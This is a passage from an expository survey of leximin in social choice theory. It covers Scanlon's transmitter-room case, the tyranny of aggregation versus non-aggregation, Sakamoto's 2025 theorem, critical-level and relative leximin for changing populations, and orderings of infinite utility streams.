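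Hammond's characterisation of leximin avoids the objection because it relies on an explicit moral claim, Hammond equity, instead of an invariance axiom. Someone who reached leximin through ordinal level comparability now also has to defend a moral claim and cannot rely on the difficulty of measuring welfare.

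## How does refusing to add up small losses lead to leximin?

Many people who reject Hammond equity accept the much milder principle that tiny losses should not outweigh one person's large gain merely because very many people bear them. In the 2025 paper, Sakamoto proves that a version of this principle also leads to leximin when combined with anonymity, strong Pareto and the assumption that copying a whole population does not change how two states compare.

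The standard example comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where equipment has crushed his hand and keeps giving him agonising electric shocks. Freeing him would take the station off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, whether one million people are watching or a hundred million.

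A utilitarian's answer depends on the size of the audience. If Jones would lose 1,000 units of welfare by waiting and each viewer would lose 0.001 from the interruption, utilitarianism implies that it is right to rescue him when there are fewer than a million viewers and wrong when there are more. Prioritarian rules such as the sum of square roots may give Jones more weight, but a large enough audience still outweighs him. Sakamoto (2025), in *Three Challenges in Evaluating Social Welfare and Well-being*, considers this a serious flaw in simple versions of both prioritarianism and rank-weighted utilitarianism.

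### Two axioms

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden built a formal dilemma out of such cases in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010). Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, restate their axiom of *minimal non-aggregation*. There must be a low level of welfare q, a higher level r, a gain α and a smaller loss β such that the following change never makes things worse, whatever the size of the population:

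- One of the worst-off people, who has at most q, gains at least α.
- Any number of the best-off people, who have at least r, lose at most β each and remain the best-off.
- Nobody else's welfare changes.

Supporters of the axiom may set β as low as they like, as long as it is above zero and the same for every population. The axiom is also weaker than Scanlon's view. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne point out in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* that Scanlon would rescue Jones whether or not he is the worst-off person.

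*Replication invariance* requires u to be at least as good as v exactly when the k-fold copy of u is at least as good as the k-fold copy of v. A k-fold copy replaces each person with k people at the same level, so the twofold copy of (3, 10) is (3, 3, 10, 10). The axiom doesn't compare populations of different sizes. Utilitarianism satisfies it because copying multiplies both sums by k. Leximin also satisfies it because copying preserves the two levels at the first position where the sorted lists differ.

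### Why a little aggregation is already too much

Few people think the worst-off should take priority in every conflict. Fleurbaey and Tungodden's *minimal aggregation* requires that it is sometimes acceptable for one person to lose so that everyone else can gain. For at least one population size, and for every vector of that size, there must be a loss small enough and a gain large enough that things get no worse if one person bears the loss and all the others receive the gain. Leximin violates this whenever the person who loses is the worst-off.

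No ranking satisfies both minimal axioms together with weak Pareto, the Pigou–Dalton principle and replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a society of 500, using versions of the two axioms under which the change is strictly better. Suppose that a gain of at least 2 to one of the worst-off, who is below 10, justifies a loss of 1 to each of the best-off, who are above 80. Suppose also that in a society of five, gains of at least 50 to four people justify a loss of less than 5 to the fifth. Then (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100). To get a society of 500, they copy both vectors 100 times, and they start from the enlarged version of the first.

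| Steps taken | 100 poor people | 400 rich people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all at 0 | 200 |
| 1 | one at 3, the rest at 0 | 199 |
| 2 | two at 3, the rest at 0 | 198 |
| 100 | all at 3 | 100 |

At each step one poor person gains 3 and each rich person loses 1, which is an improvement by the first supposition. The last row is the hundredfold copy of (3, 100, 100, 100, 100), so that copy cannot be worse than the copy of (0, 200, 200, 200, 200). By replication invariance, the same holds for the original five people, which contradicts the second supposition.

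The axiom forbids adding up the losses of different people, but each rich person's own losses still add up. Each rich person loses 1 at each step, for a total of 100 over the 100 steps.

We need the Pigou–Dalton principle if the smallest gain the non-aggregation axiom covers is larger than the loss the aggregation axiom allows. Suppose the one person in five may lose only 0.5. If every poor person gained 2, they would end up at 2 instead of 0.5, and there would be no contradiction. But we can make 400 copies and, after each step, share the gain of 2 equally among the 400 poor people through Pigou–Dalton transfers. Each then gains 0.005 per step, and after 100 steps the poor are all at 0.5 while the rich are at 100.

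The same problem arises if we ask which states are permissible instead of which are better. If all 101 states in the sequence are available, each of the first 100 is impermissible because the next one is available, and the last is impermissible because the first is available. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove more generally that a theory that always permits at least one option must give up one of the other conditions.

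### From non-aggregation to maximin

Dropping the aggregation axiom removes the contradiction, but Fleurbaey and Tungodden conclude that anyone who accepts non-aggregation and replication invariance must still accept maximin's strict rankings, so even a tiny gain to the worst-off justifies large losses to any number of well-off people. They call this the "tyranny of non-aggregation", and they call sacrificing the worst-off for tiny gains to many others the "tyranny of aggregation".

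This conclusion depends on the non-aggregation axiom holding for every pair of levels q and r, with a suitable β for each. If the axiom is required for only one pair, a rule based on a poverty line can satisfy it. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule that first compares the total shortfall below the line and uses an ordinary prioritarian sum if the shortfalls are equal. With the line at 20 and square roots as the prioritarian scale, nobody is poor in either (30, 100) or (31, 32), so the rule compares the sums of square roots and ranks (30, 100) higher, whereas maximin ranks (31, 32) higher.

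The rule allows some aggregation among poor people, but none between people below the line and people above it. If one person just below the line can gain a trivial amount, the rule favours that gain even if it brings everyone else down to the line. It therefore avoids maximin but is still subject to the tyranny of non-aggregation.

### Sakamoto's theorem

Sakamoto removes the thresholds. *Strong non-aggregation* concerns changes in which one person gains α, any number of others lose β each but remain better off than the person who gains, and nobody else's welfare changes. It requires that for every gain α there be a smaller loss β, which may depend only on α, such that no such change makes things worse.

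Leximin is the only quasi-ordering that satisfies strong non-aggregation, anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance, at least for comparisons between populations of the same size. Strong non-aggregation nevertheless looks much milder than Hammond equity. When two people's interests conflict, a utilitarian would accept every change that is an improvement under strong non-aggregation, because the gain is larger than the loss. Under Hammond equity, a gain of 0.1 for the worse-off person can justify a loss of 7 for the better-off one.

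Suppose one person has 10, three others have 100 each, and a gain of 1 to a worse-off person justifies a loss of 0.1 to each better-off person, however many there are.

1. Make 500 copies, so that 500 people have 10 and 1,500 have 100.
2. Raise one poor person to 11 and lower every rich person to 99.9. Total welfare falls by 149, but by strong non-aggregation the change makes things no worse.
3. Do the same for the other 499 poor people. All the poor now have 11 and all the rich have 50.
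4. By transitivity, the result is at least as good as the society in the first step. By replication invariance, (11, 50, 50, 50) is at least as good as (10, 100, 100, 100).

With 889 copies the rich would end at 11.1, so (11, 11.1, 11.1, 11.1) is also at least as good as the original. The argument still works if the permitted loss is smaller. If it were a millionth of a unit, we would need 88.9 million copies.

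Leximin also has to break ties when the worst-off person is at the same level in both distributions. We can show that (2, 5, 9) is better than (2, 4, 30) by supposing that a gain of 0.5 justifies a loss of 0.05 and making 522 copies of everyone. The table gives the levels of each group of copies.

| Vector | Change from the previous vector | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 30) | start | |
| (2, 4.2, 31) | the second and third groups gain | strictly better, by strong Pareto |
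| (2, 4.7, 4.9) | 522 steps, each giving 0.5 to one person in the second group and taking 0.05 from everyone in the third | no worse, by strong non-aggregation |
| (2, 5, 9) | the second and third groups gain | strictly better, by strong Pareto |

The people at 2 are bystanders throughout. For any other pair of vectors, anonymity lets us sort the entries of each. We then find the lowest rank at which the vectors differ, treat everyone below it as a bystander, and choose levels and a number of copies in the same way.

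Minimal non-aggregation gives priority only to the worst-off, so it would not be enough here even if it held for every pair of levels. For example, a rule could compare the lowest level first, then the number of people at that level (preferring fewer), and then the sum. This rule satisfies minimal non-aggregation, anonymity, strong Pareto, the Pigou–Dalton principle and replication invariance. But unlike leximin, it ranks (2, 4, 30) above (2, 5, 9), because each has one person at 2 and the first has the larger sum.

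### A loss that shrinks as the population grows

The theorem would fail if the permitted loss could depend on the size of the population, because utilitarianism would then satisfy the non-aggregation axiom. In a society of n people, the permitted loss could be set at α/n. If one person gained α and each of the others lost α/n, their combined loss would be less than α.

In the society of 2,000, a utilitarian would accept a loss of at most 1/1,500 to each rich person when one poor person gains 1. After 500 steps the rich would have lost a third of a unit each, leaving them at 99⅔ instead of 50. The sum for the original four people would still be 310, so copying them would not justify a larger loss to the rich.

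Scanlon's judgement supports a fixed loss, because he would interrupt the match however many people were watching. But his case concerns an hour of agony and fifteen minutes of football, while strong non-aggregation applies to every gain, including relief from a slight itch, and to people at every level of welfare. Fleurbaey and colleagues note that giving priority to the worst-off person may seem implausible when that person is already extremely rich and the others are only slightly richer, since a trivial benefit to one rich person could then justify an enormous total loss. Someone can reject the axiom for this reason and still agree with Scanlon about Jones.

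### Weights that halve at every rank

Dropping replication invariance allows very different rules, such as the *geometric Gini* rule discussed by Fleurbaey and colleagues. This is a form of rank-weighted utilitarianism that gives the best-off rank a weight of 1, the next rank down 2, then 4, 8 and so on. Each rank has more weight than all the better-off ranks combined, as 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. A gain of 1 to anyone therefore outweighs a loss of up to 1 each to all the people who are better off and remain so, however many there are.

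This rule satisfies strong non-aggregation, anonymity, strong Pareto and the Pigou–Dalton principle. It also satisfies minimal aggregation, because every rank has some weight in a population of a given size. For example, with four people, (10, 100, 100, 100) scores 780 and (11, 50, 50, 50) scores 438.

The ranking reverses once there are six copies of each person. The poorest six of the 24 people then have nearly all the weight, so their gains of 1 each outweigh the others' losses of 50 each. The simplest violation of replication invariance needs only two copies.

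| Population | Equal state | Unequal state | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 5) scores 15 | (3, 10) scores 16 | unequal |
| Two copies | (5, 5, 5, 5) scores 75 | (3, 3, 10, 10) scores 66 | equal |

The weights don't have to halve from one rank to the next. Asheim and Zuber consider rules that give each rank, counting from the bottom, a weight that doesn't depend on population size. Such a rule satisfies both minimal axioms exactly when the second rank has positive weight and every rank has at least some fixed fraction of the combined weight of all the ranks above it. Weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... fall too slowly, because the ranks above the hundredth together weigh about 100 times as much as it does, and those above the thousandth about 1,000 times as much. If each weight is instead the previous one divided by 1.01, the ranks above any given rank never weigh more than 100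 times as much as it does. A gain at one rank then justifies losses of up to a hundredth of its size at every rank above.

But even weights that fall this gently come close to zero in a large population. In Sakamoto's example, where the weights apply to the square roots of people's welfare, the rule ranks a million people at 100 each above a state in which one person has 90, 999 have 100 and 999,000 have 300. One person's loss of 10 outweighs a gain of 200 for almost everyone else, so in large societies the rule comes close to the tyranny it was meant to avoid.

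### Should the number of copies matter?

Replication invariance is an easily overlooked premise. The 2010 abstract lists it as a condition, but the abstract of an earlier version, *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2006), derives maximin from non-aggregation without mentioning it.

Replication invariance, which requires a rule to ignore copying, matters so much because of its effect on rank weights. A rank-weighted rule that satisfies it must attach its weights to fractions of the population, such as the poorest tenth, instead of to individual ranks. One person is a tenth of a society of ten but only a millionth of a society of a million. As the society grows, the worst-off person's weight therefore shrinks to almost nothing unless the rule puts all the weight at the very bottom. Asheim and Zuber prove that, among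 the rank-weighted rules they consider, only those that look solely at the worst-off person satisfy both replication invariance and minimal non-aggregation.

One argument for the axiom involves two identical islands with no contact between them, each facing a choice between (5, 5) and (3, 10). The geometric Gini rule ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5) on each island, but ranks (5, 5) on both islands above (3, 10) on both if we treat them as one society. It is hard to see why the other island should change what is better on this one. Giving up the axiom also lets the number of unaffected people greatly affect the ranking. Under the geometric Gini rule, a gain of 1 to Ann justifies a loss of up to 2 to Carol if nobody is between them in the order, but up to 2,048 if ten unaffected people are between them.

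The best argument against replication invariance is that more people suffer from inequality in a larger population. Fleurbaey and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the same degree of inequality more alarming, although they find the axiom compelling. But copying (3, 10) doubles the number of people who benefit from the inequality as well as the number who suffer from it. Rejecting the axiom on these grounds means thinking that the number of badly-off people matters in a way that the number of well-off people does not. Scanlon's example suggests this asymmetry. It makes no difference to him whether there are one million viewers or a hundred million, but he could still think it worse for two people to be trapped than one.

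### Enough people or a large enough share

Sakamoto considers minimal aggregation too weak, because it may hold for only one population size and lets the amounts vary from one vector to another. Two stronger axioms fix the amounts and also apply to larger populations. Under *quantitative aggregation*, a certain small loss to one person is acceptable if at least a fixed number m of others each receive a certain larger gain. *Ratio aggregation* instead requires a fixed share of the population to gain.

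Quantitative aggregation contradicts minimal non-aggregation even without assuming replication invariance or the Pigou–Dalton principle. Suppose that, in a society of 186 people, a gain of 2 to one of the worst-off justifies a loss of 1 to each of the best-off, while gains of 5 to each of ten people justify a loss of 1 to one other person.

| Stage | 6 poor people | 180 rich people |
|---|---|---|
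| Start | 10 | 100 |
| After 6 uses of non-aggregation | 12 | 94 |
| After 18 uses of quantitative aggregation | 9 | 99 |

In the second stage, each poor person loses 1 three times, and each time a different group of ten rich people gains 5. Under the two axioms, no step makes things worse. This contradicts weak Pareto, because everybody is worse off at the end than at the start. We therefore cannot say both that no number of small losses outweighs a large gain and that some fixed number of large gains always outweighs a small loss.

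Ratio aggregation is compatible with minimal non-aggregation if we drop replication invariance, and Sakamoto constructs a rule that satisfies both. The rule combines average welfare with the total shortfall below a poverty line. For example, the line could be at 20, with a weight of 0.8 on the average and 0.2 on the shortfall.

If a poor person gains 5 and stays below the line, the score rises by at least 1. If everybody else is rich and loses 1, the average falls by less than 1 and the score by less than 0.8. The gain therefore outweighs the losses, however many rich people there are. If half the population gains 5, the score rises by at least 2, which more than offsets a loss of 1 to one poor person. Sakamoto states that a rule of this kind exists whenever the two axioms use the same gain and the same loss. In a large population, though, the share of people who gain must also be at least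 the square of the ratio of the loss to the gain, which is 4 per cent here.

Under this rule, the number of poor people matters but the number of rich people does not, which is the asymmetry that Scanlon's example suggested. The rule therefore violates replication invariance. It ranks (10, 100, 100, 100) above (11, 50, 50, 50) for the original four people, but below it when there are 150 copies of each person.

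Sakamoto admits that the rule can also demand a terrible sacrifice. With the poverty line at 0 and the same weights, one person in a huge society may fall from 0 to −100 if everyone else rises from 100 to 200, because the score rises from about 80 to about 140. Sakamoto names this society Omelas, after Ursula Le Guin's story of a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Capping how much anyone's welfare can add to the average would prevent the sacrifice, but large gains to people who are already well off would then count for almost nothing.

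### Giving up transitivity

Someone who refuses to add up losses across people might still object that a single person's losses add up. In the 500 copies, every rich person eventually loses 50 so that every poor person can gain 1, so if we compare people one at a time, the rich have the stronger complaint.

Fleurbaey and colleagues examine a view of this kind, which they attribute to Thomas Nagel and Scanlon. A person's complaint about a state is how much better off they would be in the alternative, measured on a prioritarian scale such as the square root. The better state is the one in which the largest complaint is smaller. On this view, each of the 500 small steps is an improvement but the overall change is for the worse, so the view cannot be transitive, and three states are enough to produce a cycle.

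| First state | Second state | Largest complaint about the first | Largest complaint about the second | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 15) | (1, 0, 17) | 0.25 | 1 | first |
| (1, 0, 17) | (0, 0, 25) | 0.88 | 1 | first |
| (0, 0, 25) | (1, 1, 15) | 1 | 1.13 | first |

To avoid the cycle, we could measure each complaint against the best the person could get from any available option. With all three states available, (1, 0, 17) is then the best choice. But if we remove (0, 0, 25), the best choice becomes (1, 1, 15), and this change violates contraction consistency. Two of the three authors think that any acceptable theory must satisfy this condition, and the third does not.

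The problem extends beyond this view. Limited aggregation is the view that whether we should add up competing claims depends on how strong they are. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, report that Patrick Tomlin and Alastair Norcross have accused limited aggregation in general of violating transitivity, separability and contraction consistency.

### Do people hold the conflicting views?

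*The Tyranny Puzzle in Welfare Economics*, by Fleurbaey, Cowell and Tungodden, reports a questionnaire study in which a majority of participants rejected both tyrannies. Participants included people at the London School of Economics and the Norwegian School of Economics.

In one scenario, people with an income of £50,000 each lost £1 so that one person with an income of £10,000 could gain. Participants who approved said how large the gain would have to be. In the other scenario, the person with £10,000 lost £1 and richer people gained £100 each. Participants who approved said how many richer people would have to gain. About half the participants saw the scenarios in the opposite order.

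The answers varied widely. In the first scenario, about 37 per cent of the gains that participants required were less than a tenth of the median, and 15 per cent were more than ten times the median. In the second scenario, 23 per cent of the answers were that a gain to a single richer person would be enough.

Ordinary answers lead to a contradiction in a population the size of a small city. Suppose a participant requires a gain of £100 in the first scenario and ten richer people in the second, and would give the same answers if the incomes were slightly different.

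1. Take one person with £10,000 and ten with £50,000. By the second answer, it is no worse if the first has £9,999 and the others have £50,100.
2. Make 10,101 copies of all eleven people, which gives a population of 111,111.
3. By the first answer, one poor person may gain £100 at a cost of £1 to every rich person. Share the £100 equally among all the poor.
4. Do this 101 times. The rich now have £49,999 and the poor have slightly less than £10,000, so everybody has less than at the start.

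The two answers contradict each other only if the participant also accepts equalising transfers and replication invariance. The first answer also might not reflect a refusal to add up losses. Some participants explained that £1 means little to a rich person and that extra money does more for a poor one. A utilitarian could say the same, and would approve of the transfer until the number of rich people became too large.

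## Which results carry over to changing or infinite populations?

The theorems so far apply only to states with the same finite number of people. But some policies affect how many people will exist, and others affect a series of generations with no known end. Extending leximin to changing populations requires only one further judgement, about when an extra life makes things better. With infinitely many generations, no explicitly describable version of leximin satisfies both completeness and strong Pareto in full.

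### When the number of people changes

Strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond equity apply only to comparisons between vectors of the same length, so they do not determine whether adding a third person with utility 20 to (6, 9) makes things better, worse or neither. Replication invariance does not settle this either, because it does not rank a population against its own copies.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Leximin population ethics*, use *critical-level leximin* to compare populations of different sizes. A critical level is a level of welfare at which adding a person, without affecting anyone else, leaves the state as good as before. The rule adds imaginary people at this level to the smaller population until the numbers match and then applies leximin, so the ranking can depend on the level chosen.

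| Critical level | (6, 9) after the addition | Compared with | Better state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (5, 6, 9) | (4, 8, 20) | the two-person state |
| 3 | (3, 6, 9) | (4, 8, 20) | the three-person state |

The main axioms in the 1996 characterisation are Hammond equity and *independence of the utilities of the dead*. The second requires that the ranking of two states not depend on how well off people were whose lives are over and were the same in both. Kamaga (2017), in *Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles*, uses a broader axiom, *existence independence*, under which adding the same people to both states never changes the ranking. Kamaga's other axioms are strong Pareto, anonymity, Hammond equity and the assumption that at least one state has a critical level.

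If one state has a critical level, every other state has the same one. For example, if (6, 9) and (6, 9, 5) are equally good, the critical level is 5 in every state.

1. Add two people at 1 and 40 to both. By existence independence, (6, 9, 1, 40) and (6, 9, 5, 1, 40) are equally good.
2. Remove the people at 6 and 9 from both. By existence independence and anonymity, (1, 40) and (1, 40, 5) are equally good.

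The same steps work for any other population, so 5 is the critical level for every population. We can therefore add people at level 5 to the smaller of any two populations until both are the same size, without changing how good it is. By Hammond's theorem, leximin then ranks the two.

The axioms do not fix the critical level, and every choice has a drawback. Let 0 be the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. If the critical level is 5, adding someone at 3 makes things worse, although that person's life is worth living and nobody else is worse off. If the critical level is 0, the rule implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than billions of excellent ones. Under leximin, the larger population needs only one more person. A positive critical level avoids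 this conclusion but has a similar implication. Zuber (2018), in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, objects that any population with excellent lives is then worse than one with a single additional person in which everybody is barely above the critical level. With the level at 5, ten billion people at 100 are worse than ten billion and one people at 5.1.

We could instead hold that the size of a population does not matter, which suits comparisons of living standards between countries. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2009), in *Universal Social Orderings*, call the resulting rule *relative leximin*. It treats a population as equally good as any number of copies of it combined. To compare (6, 9) with (4, 8, 20), it therefore combines three copies of the first and two of the second, and applies leximin to the two resulting groups of six.

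Fleurbaey and Tadenuma show that leximin cannot combine this indifference to copying with critical levels. Suppose z were a critical level for (2, 8), so that adding someone at z made no difference. Three copies of (2, 8) would then be as good as two copies of (2, z, 8), so (2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8) would be as good as (2, 2, z, z, 8, 8). But under leximin, the second is better if z is above 2, and the first is better otherwise.

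### Generations without end

Economists usually represent an endless future as a *stream*, an infinite list of welfare levels with one number for each generation. Anonymity conflicts with strong Pareto here if it treats every rearrangement of a stream as equally good. Raising the second generation in (1, 0, 1, 0, …) from 0 to 1 still leaves infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so the new stream is a rearrangement of the old one. Anonymity then makes the two streams equally good, although strong Pareto implies that the new one is better. Most writers therefore keep only *finite anonymity*, which applies only to rearrangements of finitely many generations.

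Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2004), in *The Possibility of Ordering Infinite Utility Streams*, extend leximin to infinite streams of utility levels, one for each generation. Their relation ranks one stream at least as high as another if, for some date, leximin ranks the first at least as high over the generations up to that date and every later generation is at least as well off in the first. They prove that a complete ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and Hammond equity if and only if it agrees with this relation on every pair of streams the relation compares. The proof applies Hammond's theorem to streams that are identical after some date, then uses strong Pareto to handle any later differences.

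The relation leaves many pairs unranked. Leximin for a finite society ranks (2, 3, 3, 3) above (1, 9, 9, 9), but the relation does not rank (2, 3, 3, 3, …) against (1, 9, 9, 9, …), because every later generation is better off in the second stream.

Geir Asheim and Bertil Tungodden's *leximin overtaking*, introduced in 2004, settles this case. It prefers one stream to another if, for every date from some point on, leximin prefers the first stream when both are cut off at that date. As Lombardi and colleagues explain, the extra axiom it needs replaces the tail of one stream with the tail of the other. Suppose that (2, 3, …, 3, 9, 9, …) is better than (1, 9, 9, 9, …) however late we switch from 3 to 9. Then (2, 3, 3, 3, …) must also be better than (1, 9, 9, 9, …).

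Even this leaves some pairs of streams unranked, such as (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …). The first is ahead after one generation, the second after three, the first again after five, and so on for ever. In *Q-anonymous social welfare relations on infinite utility streams*, Kamaga and Kojima (2007) rank more pairs by strengthening anonymity while keeping strong Pareto and Hammond equity.

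### Complete rankings that nobody can describe

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there are complete rankings that satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity. He started with an incomplete ranking and used a theorem that every such ranking has a complete extension. But the theorem depends on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians select one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for the selection.

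Lauwers (2009) shows in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* that this dependence is unavoidable, even when every generation's welfare is either 0 or 1. The proof uses any complete ranking to construct a non-Ramsey collection of sets of dates.

1. Take an infinite set of dates, such as {1, 3, 6, 10, …}. It divides the generations into blocks: 1–2, 3–5, 6–9 and so on. Let stream a have 1 in the first, third and every other odd-numbered block, and 0 elsewhere. Let stream b have 1 in the even-numbered blocks and 0 elsewhere.
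2. Put the set of dates in the collection if b is strictly better than a.
3. Remove the date 1 from the set. The first block now starts at 3, so the new a is the old b, and the new b is the old a without its first block of 1s. If the old b was better than the old a, the new a is better than the new b. The smaller set is therefore outside the collection.
4. Other removals turn a set outside the collection into one inside it. Every infinite set of dates thus has infinite subsets of both kinds.

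Mathematicians call such a collection a non-Ramsey set. Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that the usual axioms of set theory, without the axiom of choice, do not imply that one exists.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, reaches a similar result through probability theory. If welfare can take any value between 0 and 1, a complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and even just weak Pareto has no measurable graph, meaning that we cannot consistently assign a probability to the set of pairs it puts in a given order. Zame also shows that nobody can describe such a ranking, in the sense that if a formula of set theory defines a ranking, the standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, cannot prove that the ranking meets these conditions. The paper also claimed that any such ranking leaves almost all pairs without a strict order, but a correction by Greinecker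 and Nielsen, published under the same title, gives a counterexample and confirms the other results.

Lauwers describes a complete version of leximin for infinite streams. It ranks one stream above another if the dates at which leximin ranks it higher form a "large" set. The large sets are those in a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that contains exactly one of any set and its complement. The rule satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and Hammond equity. But nobody can specify a free ultrafilter, so nobody can determine whether the even dates or the odd dates form a large set.

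A utilitarian who wants a complete ranking with the same two properties faces the same obstacle, so none of this is a weakness particular to leximin.

### Ignoring generations at infinite rank

Asheim and Zuber (2012), in *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams*, keep completeness and give up part of strong Pareto. A generation's rank is one more than the number of generations worse off than it, so it is infinite if infinitely many are worse off. Their relation does not count gains to generations of infinite rank. To compare two streams, they find the lowest level that each stream keeps returning to or approaching, lower every generation above that level to it, and then compare the resulting streams rank by rank from the bottom. The relation has an explicit definition and treats all rearrangements of a stream as equally good, including infinite ones.

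This characterisation does not assume Hammond equity. The argument for preferring (2, 3, 3, 3, …) to (1, 9, 9, 9, …) uses the fact that the streams are infinite.

1. Suppose, on the contrary, that (1, 9, 9, 9, …) is at least as good.
2. Add a generation at 3 to the start of both. One axiom, *independent future*, says that this does not change the ranking. By anonymity, we can move the new generation into second place.
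3. The first stream is still (2, 3, 3, 3, …), because it already had infinitely many 3s. The second is now (1, 3, 9, 9, …), and it is still at least as good as the first.
4. Repeat this as often as we like. The stream (1, 3, …, 3, 9, 9, …) remains at least as good as (2, 3, 3, 3, …), however many 3s it contains.
5. A restricted continuity axiom extends the verdict to the limit, so (1, 3, 3, 3, …) is at least as good as (2, 3, 3, 3, …). This contradicts a form of strong Pareto that applies to streams in which welfare never falls.

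The continuity axiom in step 5 is a stronger assumption than it looks. However many 3s we add, infinitely many generations still have 9, so the second stream's advantage does not become smaller or less widespread, but only moves to higher ranks. Asheim and Zuber themselves say that the axiom expresses priority for the worse-off.

The three ways of extending leximin disagree about simple cases.

| First stream | Second stream | Bossert and colleagues | Leximin overtaking | Asheim and Zuber |
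|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 3, 3, …) | (1, 9, 9, 9, …) | unranked | first | first |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, …) | (0, 0, 0, 0, …) | first | first | tie |
| (0, 1, 1, 1, …) | (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …) | unranked | second | first |
| (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …) | unranked | unranked | tie |

Some of Asheim and Zuber's ties are hard to accept. If all generations have 1, raising all but generations 10, 100, 1,000 and so on to 9 makes no difference, because infinitely many remain at 1. The relation violates even weak Pareto, since it ranks (2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, …) and (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …) as equally good although every generation has twice as much in the first.

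Full anonymity makes some violation of this kind inevitable. Suppose the generations' levels are …, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, …, with no highest or lowest level. If every generation drops to the next level down, all of them are worse off, but the list of levels is unchanged, so full anonymity ranks the two situations as equally good.

Asheim and Zuber suggest that anyone who accepts leximin's extreme priority might reasonably disregard a generation that is better off than infinitely many others. That would explain why its gain should not outweigh a loss to one of those others, but not why the gain should count for nothing when nobody loses, as in the move from (0, 0, 0, …) to (1, 0, 0, …).

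### How far each of the four routes extends

The characterisation based on Hammond equity carries over most widely. It extends to critical-level leximin for changing populations and to the incomplete relations for infinite streams, and Kamaga combines the two for infinite sequences of generations of different sizes. Lombardi and colleagues characterise leximin overtaking using the weak harm principle instead of an equity axiom.

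The approach that compares only welfare levels is harder to extend to changing populations, because a fixed critical level violates ordinal level comparability. If the critical level is 5, adding someone at 5.5 to a single person at 6 makes things better. If we subtract 2 from everyone's welfare, we are adding someone at 3.5 to a person at 4, which makes things worse. Ordinal level comparability can therefore apply only to comparisons between populations of equal size, unless the critical level changes with the scale.

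Fleurbaey and Tadenuma come close to such an extension by a different method. They rank distributions of goods among people with given preferences, and compare how well off two people are using only the indifference curves through each person's bundle, so the sizes of welfare gains play no role. Their mild fairness axiom supports transfers of goods between two people with the same preferences when one has more of everything. Together with separability and some conditions on individual comparisons, this axiom gives relative leximin if copying a population makes no difference, and a form of critical-level leximin if every state has a critical level.

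None of these works extends the joint theorem of Deschamps and Gevers or derives leximin for infinite streams from an invariance axiom. Bossert and colleagues use an invariance axiom under which adding a separate amount to each generation's welfare in both streams doesn't change how the streams are ranked, but it leads to utilitarianism.

The non-aggregation route extends to changing populations, though Zuber's main theorem leads to maximin. Zuber assumes a version of strong non-aggregation in which everyone except the worst-off person is equally well off. A consistency axiom replaces replication invariance. It requires that if each of two groups is at least as well off in one state as in another, the two groups together are too. With continuity and a weak Pareto condition that includes anonymity, these axioms give maximin for each population size. To compare populations of different sizes,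 Zuber multiplies the lowest well-being level, if it is positive, by a factor that never falls as the population grows. If the factor starts at 1 and never exceeds 2, no number of people at level 1 can be better than one person at level 3, which avoids the repugnant conclusion. A supplement to the paper characterises leximin versions of these rules.

Sakamoto's axioms can also lead to critical-level leximin, because existence independence implies replication invariance when the ranking is complete. If u is at least as good as v, then two copies of u are at least as good as u and v together, which are at least as good as two copies of v. Strong non-aggregation can therefore replace Hammond equity in the derivation of critical-level leximin. None of these works contains a counterpart of Sakamoto's theorem for infinite streams.

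## Which assumptions do the work in each theorem?

All four theorems assume strong Pareto and anonymity. They differ in their other assumptions and in whether leximin is the only rule that satisfies all the assumptions. In the table, "equity" stands for Hammond's theorem, "levels only" for the 1977 theorem of d’Aspremont and Gevers, "levels and gains" for the joint theorem of Deschamps and Gevers, and "non-aggregation" for the theorem in Sakamoto's 2025 paper.

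| Theorem | Further axioms | Assumes completeness | Population | Fewest people | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Hammond equity | no | fixed | two | leximin |
| Levels only | separability, ordinal level comparability, minimal equity | yes | fixed | two | leximin |
| Levels and gains | separability, cardinal full comparability | yes | fixed | three | leximin, leximax, weak utilitarianism |
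| Non-aggregation | strong non-aggregation, replication invariance | no | variable | two, if the ranking also covers much larger populations | leximin |

Sakamoto states the non-aggregation theorem for three or more people, but it also holds for two, because copying a society of two gives a society of four, six or any larger even number of people. The proof uses larger societies only as copies of smaller ones.

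### Where Sakamoto's sorting is too coarse

Sakamoto sorts the literature under the same four headings and says that each distinctive assumption yields its result when combined with "standard axioms". Those axioms differ between theorems. For the equity and non-aggregation theorems, strong Pareto, anonymity and a transitive ranking are enough. The two theorems that rely on invariance also need separability and completeness, which are much more open to dispute.

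Sakamoto also links the levels-only heading to rank dictatorship, which leads to leximin only when we add separability and minimal equity.

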